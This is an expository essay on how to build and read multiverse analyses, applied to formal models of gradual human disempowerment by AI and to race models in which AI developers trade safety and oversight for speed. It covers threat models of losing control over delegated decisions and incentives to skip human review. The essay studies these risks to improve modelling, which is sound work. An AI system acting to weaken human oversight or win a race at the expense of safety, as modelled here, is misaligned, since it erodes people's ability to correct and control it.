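To show the effect on a result, Del Giudice and Gangestad generated data for 300 imaginary participants in the inflammation study. They set the direct effect at 0.20, so that one standard deviation more inflammation raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. Four biomarkers measured inflammation, three of them moderately well and one badly. They also added a few extreme values like those a laboratory error might produce.

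They first mechanically combined 19 ways of using the biomarkers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, some positive and some negative. A researcher who relied on the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression.

They excluded single biomarkers as Type N because combining biomarkers is better than using one alone. Including the weak fourth biomarker would lower the validity of the combination by about 0.06 at worst, which they judged small enough to treat the choice as Type E. Leaving outliers untreated was also Type N because some treatment is better than none, but the choice among three cut-offs was Type E. That left two combinations of biomarkers and three cut-offs, or six specifications.

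The difficult variable was fatigue, which might result from both inflammation and depression. If so, holding it constant distorts the estimate, because among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to have depression as the cause of their tiredness. But fatigue might instead be a step between inflammation and depression, in which case the analyst must hold it constant to isolate the direct effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad treated this choice as Type U (uncertain) and built two spaces of six analyses each.

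All six estimates were significant in the space that left fatigue out, ranging from 0.14 to 0.16 with a median of 0.15. None was significant in the space that held fatigue constant, where estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01 with a median of −0.02. The first space matched the causal model that generated the data. Its median is below 0.20 because the biomarkers measure inflammation imperfectly.

### Why two medians are better than one

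Removing the bad specifications helps, but the twelve that remain still need to be separated into two groups. Pooling them would give a median of about 0.08, halfway between the highest estimate in the lower group and the lowest in the upper group. None of the twelve gives an estimate near that. The median would be a compromise between two causal explanations, at most one of which is true.

The two separate medians show that the answer depends on fatigue's causal role and hardly at all on the choice of cut-off or biomarkers, whereas a median of 0.01 alone would show only that the result looks fragile. They also show that the next step is to determine that role. In this example, that would take an experiment or better theory, because both causal models predict the same pattern of associations and the existing data can't distinguish them.

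The mechanical analysis did contain this information. Del Giudice and Gangestad accept that most researchers who looked at the full plot of 1,216 results would notice that fatigue mattered. This information can be lost when someone summarises the plot, which is fairly common. *IPMAN* (2026) cites a review by Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses focused on the overall estimate and paid less attention to individual specifications. Saraceno and Calcagnì propose measures that would show whether results form separate clusters, but the analyst would still have to work out which assumption separates them.

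The comparison between 1,216 specifications and twelve supports only a limited conclusion, because Del Giudice and Gangestad designed the example and made the mechanical version deliberately thoughtless. They repeated the analysis on 500 further samples, so the result isn't a quirk of one dataset, but all 500 came from the same invented study. The simulation shows that pooling can hide a real effect, but not how often it does so in published work.

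### Measures of influence in a formal model

Measurement nonequivalence in formal models concerns which quantity represents influence. Sienicki and Sienicki score effective human agency, which concerns people's practical ability to challenge and revise decisions, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They note that the score leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Oberman's coefficient is instead the probability that a person acts as the AI adviser directs in a given round. A planner who follows the adviser nine times out of ten but could easily overrule it has a high coefficient, yet might still score close to 1 for agency.

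*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, similarly separates "situational disempowerment" in individuals from diminished agency and from deference to the AI system. A person can act entirely on their own values while having a badly distorted picture of reality. A model that tracks deference would not count this person as disempowered, so measures of deference and situational disempowerment belong in different spaces.

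A modeller can compare measures by testing them on a case where the right answer is obvious, such as the planning system that approves every application. The rate of agreement with residents fails this test, so it is Type N as a measure of influence.

The advice to combine measures doesn't carry over to formal models, because the quantities inside them have no measurement noise. Adding up biomarkers works because each contains the same signal plus its own noise, and the noise partly cancels. For the planning office, averaging the share of decisions that people review (10%), the share that match residents' wishes (90%) and the ability to take decisions back (zero) gives 33%, which doesn't measure anything.

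### Questions and mechanisms

Effect nonequivalence applies to formal models almost unchanged, because fixing a variable in a model plays the same role as holding it constant in a regression. Delegation could leave a city unable to take its decisions back because planners forget how to do the work or because the city dismisses them. A model with a constant number of planners covers only the first cause, which is enough for a claim about fading skill. But a target claim that compares a city that delegates with one that kept its planners concerns both causes, so for that claim the model with constant staff is Type N.

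The time at which an outcome is measured also matters. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* distinguishes analyses of a simulation at given moments from analyses of its long-run equilibrium. A city's position in year twenty and its position at equilibrium are different outcomes, so a space of alternatives that mixes them would show disagreement even if every modeller held the same view of cities.

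Rival mechanisms are usually Type U. In Oberman's model, a person either does what the adviser directs or does what they would have done anyway. Oberman acknowledges that this leaves out the person who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Including such people might or might not preserve more human influence, which can't be determined from the existing model. The modeller should build a second version that includes them and report it separately.

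In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman explains that pooling rival causal models is hard to interpret because only one process is the true one. But several processes could well run at once in a society, with some cities delegating to reduce errors and others to save money. That mixture is a separate specification, with stated proportions and perhaps with cities copying each other, and averaging the results of two pure models doesn't reproduce it.

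### Too few runs, too coarse a grid

Precision problems in a formal model come from computing. Suppose a city loses control in 45% of all possible runs of a random simulation, and a modeller is testing the claim that cities lose control more often than not. If the modeller runs the simulation only 20 times, there is about a one in four chance that most runs will end in a loss of control, wrongly confirming the claim. With 2,000 runs, this almost never happens.

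A coarse grid of parameter values can also distort a result. Suppose a city loses control whenever oversight costs more than 12% of its budget, and the modeller tries costs between zero and 20%. The share of specifications that end in loss depends on which values the modeller tries, even though the model stays the same. It is half with only the two end values, a third if 10% is added, and 8 out of 21, or 38%, in steps of one percentage point.

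*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) classifies mistakes of this kind and suggests ways to avoid them. An artefact is a result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller wrongly thought irrelevant. In the terms used here, the modeller has labelled a decision Type E without checking. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil, 2019) introduces three methods that help with this check: consistency analysis, robustness analysis and Latin hypercube analysis.

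A psychologist with 300 participants can't easily get 3,000, but a modeller can usually get more precise results by letting the computer run overnight. Once a precise version exists, the imprecise one is Type N (nonequivalent), and there is no reason to keep it.

### Where the comparison with statistics fails

Del Giudice and Gangestad could call an estimate of 0.15 nearly right and one of −0.02 wrong because they had simulated the data with a true effect of 0.20. Analysts of real data don't know the true effect, but one exists, so they can call an option inferior if they expect its estimate to be wrong. A formal model of disempowerment has no true effect to estimate. Unless there is a computing mistake, each specification's result follows from its assumptions. For example, if a model assumes that officials never respond to complaints, its result is correct for officials who behave that way.

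An option can therefore be inferior only because it describes the world badly or doesn't fit the target claim. Showing that it describes the world badly takes outside evidence about that assumption, such as records of what officials did with past complaints. Such evidence often doesn't exist for institutions that have never faced widespread delegation, so many decisions that a statistician might classify as Type N will be Type U here.

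In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman expect Type U decisions to be common even in ordinary social science, and point out that analysing the alternatives separately makes more work for authors and readers. If all four decision points in the space of 81 were Type U, separating them would put each of the 81 specifications in its own space, which would reproduce the original list.

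One reasonable approach is to run every alternative but report results separately only where an uncertain choice changes the verdict on the target claim. The modeller should adopt this rule before seeing any results. Instead of a percentage, the report might then give a much more useful conclusion, such as that the city can take back its decisions if managers delegate to reduce errors but not if they delegate to save money, whatever else one assumes.

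Modellers can also imitate the simulated study to some extent. They could build a detailed artificial city, set how much influence its residents have, and test which simple measures recover that level of influence. This would help to sort measures but wouldn't help with assumptions about how real institutions behave, since the artificial city would need such assumptions too.

### The worry about cherry-picking

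Del Giudice and Gangestad acknowledge the objection that researchers who decide which options are equivalent could sort them to get the result they want. They reply that sorting makes an analysis more transparent, because researchers have to publish their reasons for every classification and support them with evidence or theory. Critics can then challenge a specific classification. For example, Del Giudice and Gangestad judged the weak biomarker by its correlations with the other biomarkers and with a related gene measure, and never by its correlation with depression, so the choice could hardly have inflated the effect they were studying.

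I would not expect this to stop a determined researcher, since a reason that somebody publishes need not be the reason that moved them.

Rohrer and colleagues warn that, without preregistration, researchers may classify alternatives as equivalent based on whether they support the desired result. Honest researchers may also settle on different sets of specifications, because sorting alternatives depends on what they know about the subject. The study of adolescents' well-being concluded that any association with technology use is small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of its choices, ran their own specification curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

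*Making Uncertainty Visible* shows how hard the labelling can be. Its researchers reanalysed a study that had used the language model Deepseek-V3 to detect personality traits in politicians' statements, and they struggled to decide whether other algorithms were Type E or Type N. Deepseek-V3 had scored best on a standard accuracy test, which favoured Type N. They chose Type E because the test ignores biases that carry over into the later analysis, and because published studies had already used other algorithms. They admit that others could object. Publishing these reasons allows readers to reassess the label, and the results suggest that Type U would have been better, since two of the algorithms gave consistently lower estimates than the rest.

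The temptation is greater with formal models, because a small model runs in seconds and its builder often knows what each option does before labelling it. One remedy is to have someone else label the options. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a system for published data analyses in which one AI agent lists the options and another rates their validity before any estimate exists. In three of the ten papers they assessed, the second agent rated the paper's own headline choice invalid, a label few authors would give their own choice. But AI raters may also be biased. In Gao and Xiao's pilot study, each family of AI models favoured particular measures, and the agents explored a narrower range of options than human teams had.

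Nobody appears to have tried this with a model of disempowerment, but a simple version would be easy to arrange. The modeller describes every option without giving the results, then asks a colleague who doubts the expected conclusion to label the options independently. If they disagree and neither can persuade the other with evidence, the decision is Type U.

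## How wide the space should be

Sorting the options at a decision point determines which of them can share a space, but not how many options to look for. Someone modelling the planning office could stop at three or four well-supported delegation rules, or collect every published rule. Social scientists have argued about the same choice for regressions, and philosophers of science have an older debate about what it means when models without data agree.

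### The case for a wide space

*The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a book on multiverse analysis, argues for running the feasible alternative analyses that are normally hidden. Short argues in *Multicurious* (2026) that each choice implies statistical tests that the researcher never ran, and that researchers rarely correct for them.

A wide space can show how easily a researcher could find the result they wanted. *Visualizing vastness* plots a simulated space of 1,024 specifications, of which 42% give a significant positive effect, 57% give no significant effect and 1% give a significant negative effect. A researcher convinced that the effect is negative could publish any of the about ten specifications in that 1%. A random sample of twelve specifications would miss all of them almost 90% of the time.

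Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, built one of the largest spaces so far. They studied four topics: welfare state generosity, democratisation, public goods provision in Chinese regions, and trust in institutions. For welfare states, they had data on 33 countries and 18 explanatory variables that can be combined in 262,143 ways. They ran each combination with seven sets of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of allowing for fixed differences between countries and years, and three ways of calculating standard errors. This made 396,360,216 regressions. The other topics took between 9 and 12 million each. The study's headline figure of 3.6 billion counts estimated coefficients rather than specifications, with one for each variable in each regression, and nearly all of them come from the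 welfare data.

Most variables in the welfare data were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of their estimates, and almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. Social Policy Association's *Taking stock of welfare state determinants* mentions union density, which was significantly positive in some specifications, significantly negative in others and insignificant in the rest. Results for trust in institutions were steadier. Education and satisfaction with the government, for example, kept the expected sign. Ganslmeier and Vlandas attribute this to the larger sample.

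To find out which choices mattered, Ganslmeier and Vlandas picked a specification at random, changed one choice and recorded whether the result switched between positive, negative and insignificant. They repeated this 50,000 times for each variable, then checked the pattern with a logistic model and a neural network. Changing the countries, the period or the outcome measure mattered far more than changing the control variables, which most robustness checks vary. Ganslmeier and Vlandas don't claim that their four topics are typical of social science.

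### Auspurg's objection

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied in a letter to the same journal that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she reanalysed the data after choosing a clear estimand. Many of the original specifications were then no longer justified, and these had produced much of the instability.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas had anticipated part of this complaint. They found similar results after dropping regressions with closely correlated variables, and again after keeping only the best-fitting tenth. But good fit doesn't make a specification right for the question. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated study, holding fatigue constant would help predict depression but distort the estimated effect of inflammation, so a filter based on fit would tend to keep the wrong analysis. *New PNAS Letter by Prof.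 Katrin Auspurg* (2025), an announcement by her group, Quantitative Social Research, lists selection by fit among the practices she considers misleading.

In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) argue that researchers don't agree on what "justified" means. The fixed-effects model that Auspurg prefers can increase bias in some circumstances. A theory about the power of organised labour could apply to all rich countries, to the European Union or only to Western Europe. Researchers who study democracy choose between three well-known indices that often differ. If one side settles such questions before the analysis starts, the analysis can no longer show how much the results depend on them. They add that over 65% of the coefficients are insignificant even in Auspurg's restricted set, and that she therefore hasn't shown a robust positive association between union density and social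 spending.

The 65% share of insignificant coefficients is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks. Suppose unions do raise spending, and each analysis of a few dozen countries has a 35% chance of detecting the effect. You would then expect 65% of the coefficients to be insignificant, even though every analysis is estimating the same real effect. The signs of the significant coefficients matter more. If they are all positive, the analyses lack precision, but a mix of positive and negative signs would be a much more serious problem.

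The main finding about the sources of variation arguably supports Auspurg's position too, because a target claim is supposed to specify the countries, periods and outcome measures. Unions could have raised pensions in Western Europe before 2000 and had no effect on unemployment benefits elsewhere afterwards. The results for these two claims would differ without either being fragile. An earlier reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, also supports it. Many teams had analysed one dataset on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players and reached very different results. Auspurg and Brüderl found that the results varied only within a narrow range once they had defined the question precisely.

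Even with a precise question, researchers still have choices to make, such as which index of democracy to use. Many published claims also have no stated scope. If someone writes simply that unions raise welfare spending, critics can fairly show that this holds only for some countries and periods. Critics' own checks can be scrutinized in the same way. After Auspurg and Brüderl criticized a study of researchers' ideology, Breznau and Borjas replied with *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

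### Two spaces from the same surveys

The dispute over technology and adolescents' well-being shows that a wide space can hide a result as well as expose one. Rohrer and colleagues use it as an example of a multiverse analysis that failed to persuade. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found only a small association, while Twenge, Haidt and two co-authors (2022) found a substantial one.

The first conclusion is about adolescents and digital technology in general, and the second is about girls and social media, so both can be true. Suppose heavy use lowers well-being by 0.20 standard deviations for girls on social media, and has no effect for boys on social media or for either sex using other technology. If each of these four groups accounts for a quarter of the specifications, the median effect is zero and the mean is −0.05. "The association is small" would be a correct summary of this space, even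 though heavy social media use would still harm girls.

Narrowing the space is also risky, because anyone who searches enough groups will find one with a strong association by chance. The reason for looking at girls separately has to be something other than the size of the result, such as a known difference in how girls and boys use social media. A modeller who reports results only for small cities, or only for offices with high oversight costs, likewise needs a reason other than the size of the result.

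### How much competent analysts differ

Both disputes involve people with a position to defend. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead measured how much analysts differ when each does what they think best. They chose one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently tested each claim on the original data. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

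Only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original study's, and 57% found one within 0.2. The analysts agreed more about conclusions: 74% reached the same one as the original study, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

Every reanalyst supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, a separate count that happens to give the same percentage. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed in only about 22 studies, because $0.74^5 \approx 0.22$. Disagreement was therefore concentrated in some of the claims.

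Aczel and colleagues found no sign that better analysts agree more. Self-rated expertise made no visible difference, though most analysts rated themselves highly. Conclusions were no more robust among analyses that other experts rated high quality than among those they rated medium. Raising the standard for admission may therefore still leave a good deal of variation. Larger samples didn't produce more agreement either, which casts some doubt on Ganslmeier and Vlandas's explanation for the steadier results on trust.

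The study is less informative about Auspurg's main argument. Its organisers excluded claims they found too ambiguous, but they worded the remaining ones conceptually rather than statistically. Each analyst had to translate the claim into an estimand, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because analysts were answering different questions. The analysts also had the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published method, and some may have wanted to find something new.

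All reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments but in less than a third of the observational studies. Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave the analyst less to decide, because the experimenter controls how the data arise and works with fewer variables. The builder of a disempowerment model, by contrast, chooses almost everything, so we should expect independent modellers to disagree at least as much as these reanalysts did.

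### Three purposes, three widths

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman think the right width for a multiverse depends on its purpose. Researchers use the method for critique, persuasion and inference, and the list has to meet different requirements for each.

A critic wants to show how much freedom researchers had in choosing their analysis. Steegen et al. used the original fertility researchers' earlier publications to decide which options to include, because they wanted to cover what those researchers might realistically have done. Such a space can even include analyses with different estimands, if the researchers could plausibly have tried them. Someone criticising a published model of disempowerment could similarly collect the assumptions its builders have used elsewhere, without having to believe any of them.

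To persuade a sceptic, the results must mostly agree and the sceptic must accept the list of specifications. Rohrer used a specification curve this way in 2017 to argue that birth order makes almost no difference to narrow personality traits such as risk taking. For nearly all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. But each added specification gives a reader something else to object to, and a sceptic whose preferred specification is missing may ignore the rest. Researchers can also run a multiverse analysis and not report it if it doesn't support their conclusion.

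Using the results to decide what is true (inference) is the most demanding purpose. All the specifications have to answer the same question, and each has to be justified. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hall and others to treat every result that occurs as possible, instead of treating the share of specifications that produce it as its probability. But one absurd specification is then enough to make an absurd result "possible", so a careless addition can do more harm under this more cautious reading. Rohrer and colleagues still find the method valuable, but they urge readers not to take it too seriously.

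Researchers can't avoid arguing about the right analysis by running a multiverse. Jessica Hullman sees no reason why people would agree more easily on a whole list of analyses than on a single one. She also points out that AI agents can now generate alternative analyses of a paper with very little effort, so the work involved no longer limits the width of the space much.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends a compromise known in neuroscience as a "mini-multiverse", in which researchers preregister a small selection of the most important combinations. The paper acknowledges that choosing which combinations are important is itself a degree of freedom, and offers preregistration as its answer. It also notes that every multiverse is a selection, because nobody can list all the defensible choices.

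Another option is to report how far the alternatives move the answer. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how much the estimands of the checks differ from that of the main specification while allowing for sampling error. In a formal model without random elements, a modeller can calculate the difference directly from the results. If a city needs four years to take its decisions back under the main specification, and between three and six under the alternatives, the largest difference is two years. A claim that it takes more than two years would hold under all the alternatives, however many there were.

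### When models agree without data

The biologist Richard Levins addressed the problem of width in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that every manageable model of a population leaves something out, so he recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If the models led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, because it appeared not to depend on the details of any one model.

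Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that false models can agree on a false result. If all the models in a set agree and one of them is true, the shared result must be true, even if nobody knows which model is true. But if every model is false, their agreement may only reflect something they have in common.

Their point gives a rule for width. Suppose all 81 specifications in a space end with the city losing control, and the modeller is 60% confident that at least one of them is roughly right. The modeller can then be at least 60% confident in the result. Adding a well-supported specification that also ends in loss of control may raise this figure, because the space becomes more likely to include one that is roughly right. Adding an absurd one can't raise it and may break the agreement among the specifications. This reasoning holds only if a roughly right specification gives a roughly right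 answer. Near a tipping point, such as the boundary between the two outcomes in Huang and Vishnoi's model, a small error in an assumption can reverse the result.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defended a more modest version of Levins's idea in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes the modeller cares about, from its tractability assumptions, which keep the mathematics solvable. Their example is the economics of why industry clusters in some regions. Early models assumed that a fixed fraction of goods "melts" in transit because this made transport costs easy to handle. If the result survives when modellers replace a tractability assumption like this with another, it probably doesn't depend on that assumption. That makes it more credible that the result follows from the substantial assumptions,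 but doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

Huang and Vishnoi's model allows a clean demonstration. Their rule for delegation can be written more generally as

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\, g(\theta)$$

where $g$ is the gap in squared error between the person and the machine. Suppose someone replaces $g$ with any other smooth function that falls steadily as the person's skill rises and reaches zero when the two are equally skilled. The model then always has the same two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. The only balance point between them is unstable. It lies where the person is exactly as skilled as the machine and delegates a share

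$$p^* = \frac{1-\theta_a}{(1-\theta_a) + \Delta\theta_a}$$

of the tasks, which is one third with $\theta_a = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 2$. The squared-error formula is thus a tractability assumption as far as the possibility of collapse is concerned. Ten different formulas combined with ten values of $\kappa$ would give 100 specifications, and collapse would be possible in every one.

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova warned against giving much weight to this kind of agreement between models. They argued that the models usually share too many assumptions to count as independent, and that modellers rarely replace all the unrealistic assumptions. In their view, robustness analysis can help discover hypotheses but can't confirm them.

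In the example, all 100 specifications assume that nothing stops a person from delegating everything, and the possibility of collapse depends on that assumption. Suppose an employer caps delegation at 30% of tasks. A person who delegates 30% moves towards a skill of about 0.54, as in the fixed run described earlier, and so eventually overtakes a machine with a skill of 0.5. From then on the person delegates less and less, and skill climbs towards 1. This happens with all ten formulas and every value of $\kappa$, from any starting skill above zero. Adding the cap as a yes-or-no choice therefore cuts the share of specifications in which collapse is possible from 100% to 50%.

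*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Jonah Schupbach's account of why agreement between models counts as evidence. Earlier accounts usually relied on probabilistic independence, which models built from the same equations can hardly have. Schupbach instead considers whether each additional result rules out another explanation for the agreement. By this standard, the second formula for $g$ is worth running because it counts against the suspicion that collapse is an artefact of squared error. The tenth adds very little, and none of the formulas tests whether collapse depends on the missing cap.

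### What to run for the planning office

For the earlier target claim, that a city which delegates its planning can't take the decisions back twenty years later, the positions above would send a modeller in different directions:

| Position | What the modeller should do |
|---|---|
| Auspurg | Fix the claim, then run a few delegation rules that have good support for offices like this one |
| Ganslmeier and Vlandas | Include rules and measures that competent modellers dispute, and show which ones change the verdict |
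| Levins | Build several models of the office that simplify it in different ways |
| Orzack and Sober | Explain why at least one of the models is likely to be roughly right |
| Kuorikoski and colleagues | Replace the convenient formulas, and claim only that the result follows from the main causes |
| Odenbaugh and Alexandrova | Write down what all the versions share, and change that |

Much of this advice can be combined because it concerns different assumptions. Two or three formulas for the same delegation rule are usually enough to show whether its exact shape matters. The modeller can use the effort saved to test mechanisms that would break the pattern, such as a cap on delegation, a court that overturns decisions or a budget for retraining planners.

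Auspurg and her opponents would still disagree about rules with little evidence behind them. Her standard, applied strictly, might leave almost no specifications to run, since nobody has observed a city twenty years after it delegated its planning. Ganslmeier and Vlandas have the better argument here, provided the modeller treats the disputed rules as Type U and reports them separately. Auspurg's argument is stronger if the modeller then pools them and announces that cities lose control in 74% of specifications.

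Some modellers now use language models to play the people in a simulation, which widens the space because the results can also depend on the prompt wording and the choice of language model. *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits* tested such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that small changes to the format of their personas and the framing of their instructions shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The change that had this effect on one leading model shifted cooperation by only one point in another. A modeller who simulates the planning office this way should test many wordings on several language models before varying anything about the city. Otherwise, what looks like an effect of the delegation rule may only be an effect of the prompt wording.

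## Assumptions about competition

Competition is the usual explanation for why people would hand over more decisions to AI than they want to. If one firm skips human review and sells more cheaply, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. A modeler has to decide how many rivals there are, what they win, what they know about each other and whether they can stop.

Modellers also have to decide who the rivals are. Developers compete to build AI systems, while firms and cities compete by using them. The best-known race models describe developers and measure the risk of a disaster or the total benefit to society. Neither quantity measures people's influence, so a modeller of disempowerment can borrow these models' mechanisms but not their conclusions.

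### How many rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the other teams. The teams choose once and can't make agreements.

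Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $es$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

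$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | $\mu=1$, two teams | $\mu=1$, five teams | $\mu=5$, two teams | $\mu=5$, five teams |
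|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When capability matters little ($\mu=1$), extra teams always add risk. When it matters a lot ($\mu=5$), extra teams raise the risk if each team's capability is public and lower it if capability is private. With private information, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With public information, the leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often among five teams than among two.

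A modeller who varied the number of teams but kept information private could report that races with more teams are safer. Modellers therefore have to vary the number of teams together with what those teams know.

Of the three information assumptions, total ignorance is now difficult to defend because developers sell competing systems that anyone can compare. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. The other two assumptions remain reasonable, since a developer knows a good deal about its rivals' released systems and much less about the ones they are still training.

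The number of rivals may also be too crude a measure of competition. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) placed racers on networks, where each competed with and imitated only its neighbours. The conflict between private and collective interest was much weaker when a few racers had many connections and most had few than when all were equally connected.

### One winner or a shared market

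*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of $W$ rounds. A safe team gives up some payoff in each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed $v$. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first team to finish takes a large prize $B$, or half of it in a tie. An unsafe team loses everything with probability $r$, and a regulator may also catch it in any round. Teams tend to copy whichever teams are doing well rather than calculate their best strategy.

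When the race is short, the prize far outweighs the other payoffs, so the average payoffs per round, in units of $B/W$, are simple. The last two rows below, which are not in the original model, show the payoffs if the teams split the prize in proportion to their speed.

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team, winner takes all | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Unsafe team, winner takes all | $(1-r)v$ | $(1-r)v/2$ |
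| Safe team, shared prize | $1/2$ | $1/(1+v)$ |
| Unsafe team, shared prize | $(1-r)v^2/(1+v)$ | $(1-r)v/2$ |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when $1/2 > (1-r)v/2$, which means $r > 1-1/v$. Imitation favours safety when the payoffs in the safe row add up to more than those in the unsafe row. With a single winner, this requires $r > 1-1/(3v)$. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast ($v = 1.5$), the two thresholds for $r$ are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off safe but imitation leads to a population of unsafe teams.

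Sharing the prize leaves the first threshold at 33% and lowers the second from 78% to 45%. The dilemma zone between them shrinks from 45 percentage points to 12, so most of the original zone came from the winner-takes-all assumption.

That assumption is common. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which shares two authors with the race model, criticizes existing models for largely focusing on winner-takes-all arms races. It notes that open-source and commercial AI systems already coexist and serve different customers at different prices. A single winner is still conceivable, for example if one developer's system speeds up its own research so much that nobody can catch up. The choice is therefore Type U (uncertain).

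The length of the race matters just as much. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the benefit of each round at 4. Over 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 per round, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01, so teams care about the benefit of each round instead. Safe teams then tend to prevail. A dilemma zone remains, but there society would gain from more risk-taking, so the right policy is the reverse of the one for a short race. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that punishing every unsafe team can lower welfare even in some short races.

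Han and colleagues describe their results as robust to the number of teams. The dilemma does exist regardless of that number, but in a short race with many teams, the zone in which safety prevails without regulation disappears, because a large group is likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. An argument from the two-team model that high risks make developers careful would therefore fail in a short race with many teams.

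### Turning effort into a chance of winning

In both models the leading team wins for certain. Economists often use a softer rule called a contest function, which turns the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families. In the ratio form, with efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first rival wins with probability

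$$P_1 = \frac{x_1^m}{x_1^m + x_2^m}$$

and in the difference form with probability

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x_1-x_2)}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. The exponent $m$ and the sensitivity $k$ set how strongly effort affects the outcome.

Suppose two developers have the same budget. One puts all of it into the race (an effort of 1.0), and the other spends a fifth on oversight (an effort of 0.8). The chance that the developer without oversight wins is:

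| Efforts | Ratio, $m=1$ | Ratio, $m=5$ | Difference, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 against 0.8 | 56% | 75% | 73% |
| 10 against 8 | 56% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 10 against 9.8 | 51% | 53% | 73% |

In the first row, the last two columns look interchangeable, since effort matters a lot in both. The second row multiplies both efforts by ten, which leaves the result unchanged under the ratio form but makes oversight fatal under the difference form. A model that uses the difference form and lets budgets grow will therefore imply that nobody can devote a fifth of their budget to oversight and stay competitive, whatever else it assumes. In the third row, oversight takes a fixed 0.2 however large the budget is. The difference form then gives the same result as in the first row, while under the ratio form oversight hardly matters.

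Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya state in *Contest Functions* that multiplying all efforts by the same number leaves the ratio form unchanged, and that adding the same amount to all efforts leaves the difference form unchanged. Multiplying by ten can also be only a change of units, say from millions of dollars to hundreds of thousands. In that case $k$ has to fall from 5 to 0.5, and the answer is 73% again. A modeller who leaves $k$ at 5 will mistake the effect of changing units for a finding.

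The forms also differ on whether rivals can leave each other alone. Hirshleifer shows that peace is never an equilibrium in the ratio form, because if both sides spend nothing and split the prize, either can take all of it with the smallest effort. In the difference form, a tiny effort gives only a tiny advantage, and with a prize of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.04, neither side gains by starting to compete. Choosing the ratio form therefore rules out unprompted restraint by assumption.

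Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, keeps most of the ratio form but avoids this consequence by giving each contestant a headstart, an amount that counts towards winning before any effort. If two rivals each have a headstart $b$ and $m=1$, a rival's chance of winning initially rises at a rate of $1/(4b)$ per unit of effort, so both can stay at zero effort as long as the prize is worth no more than $4b$. A developer with many loyal customers plausibly has such a headstart.

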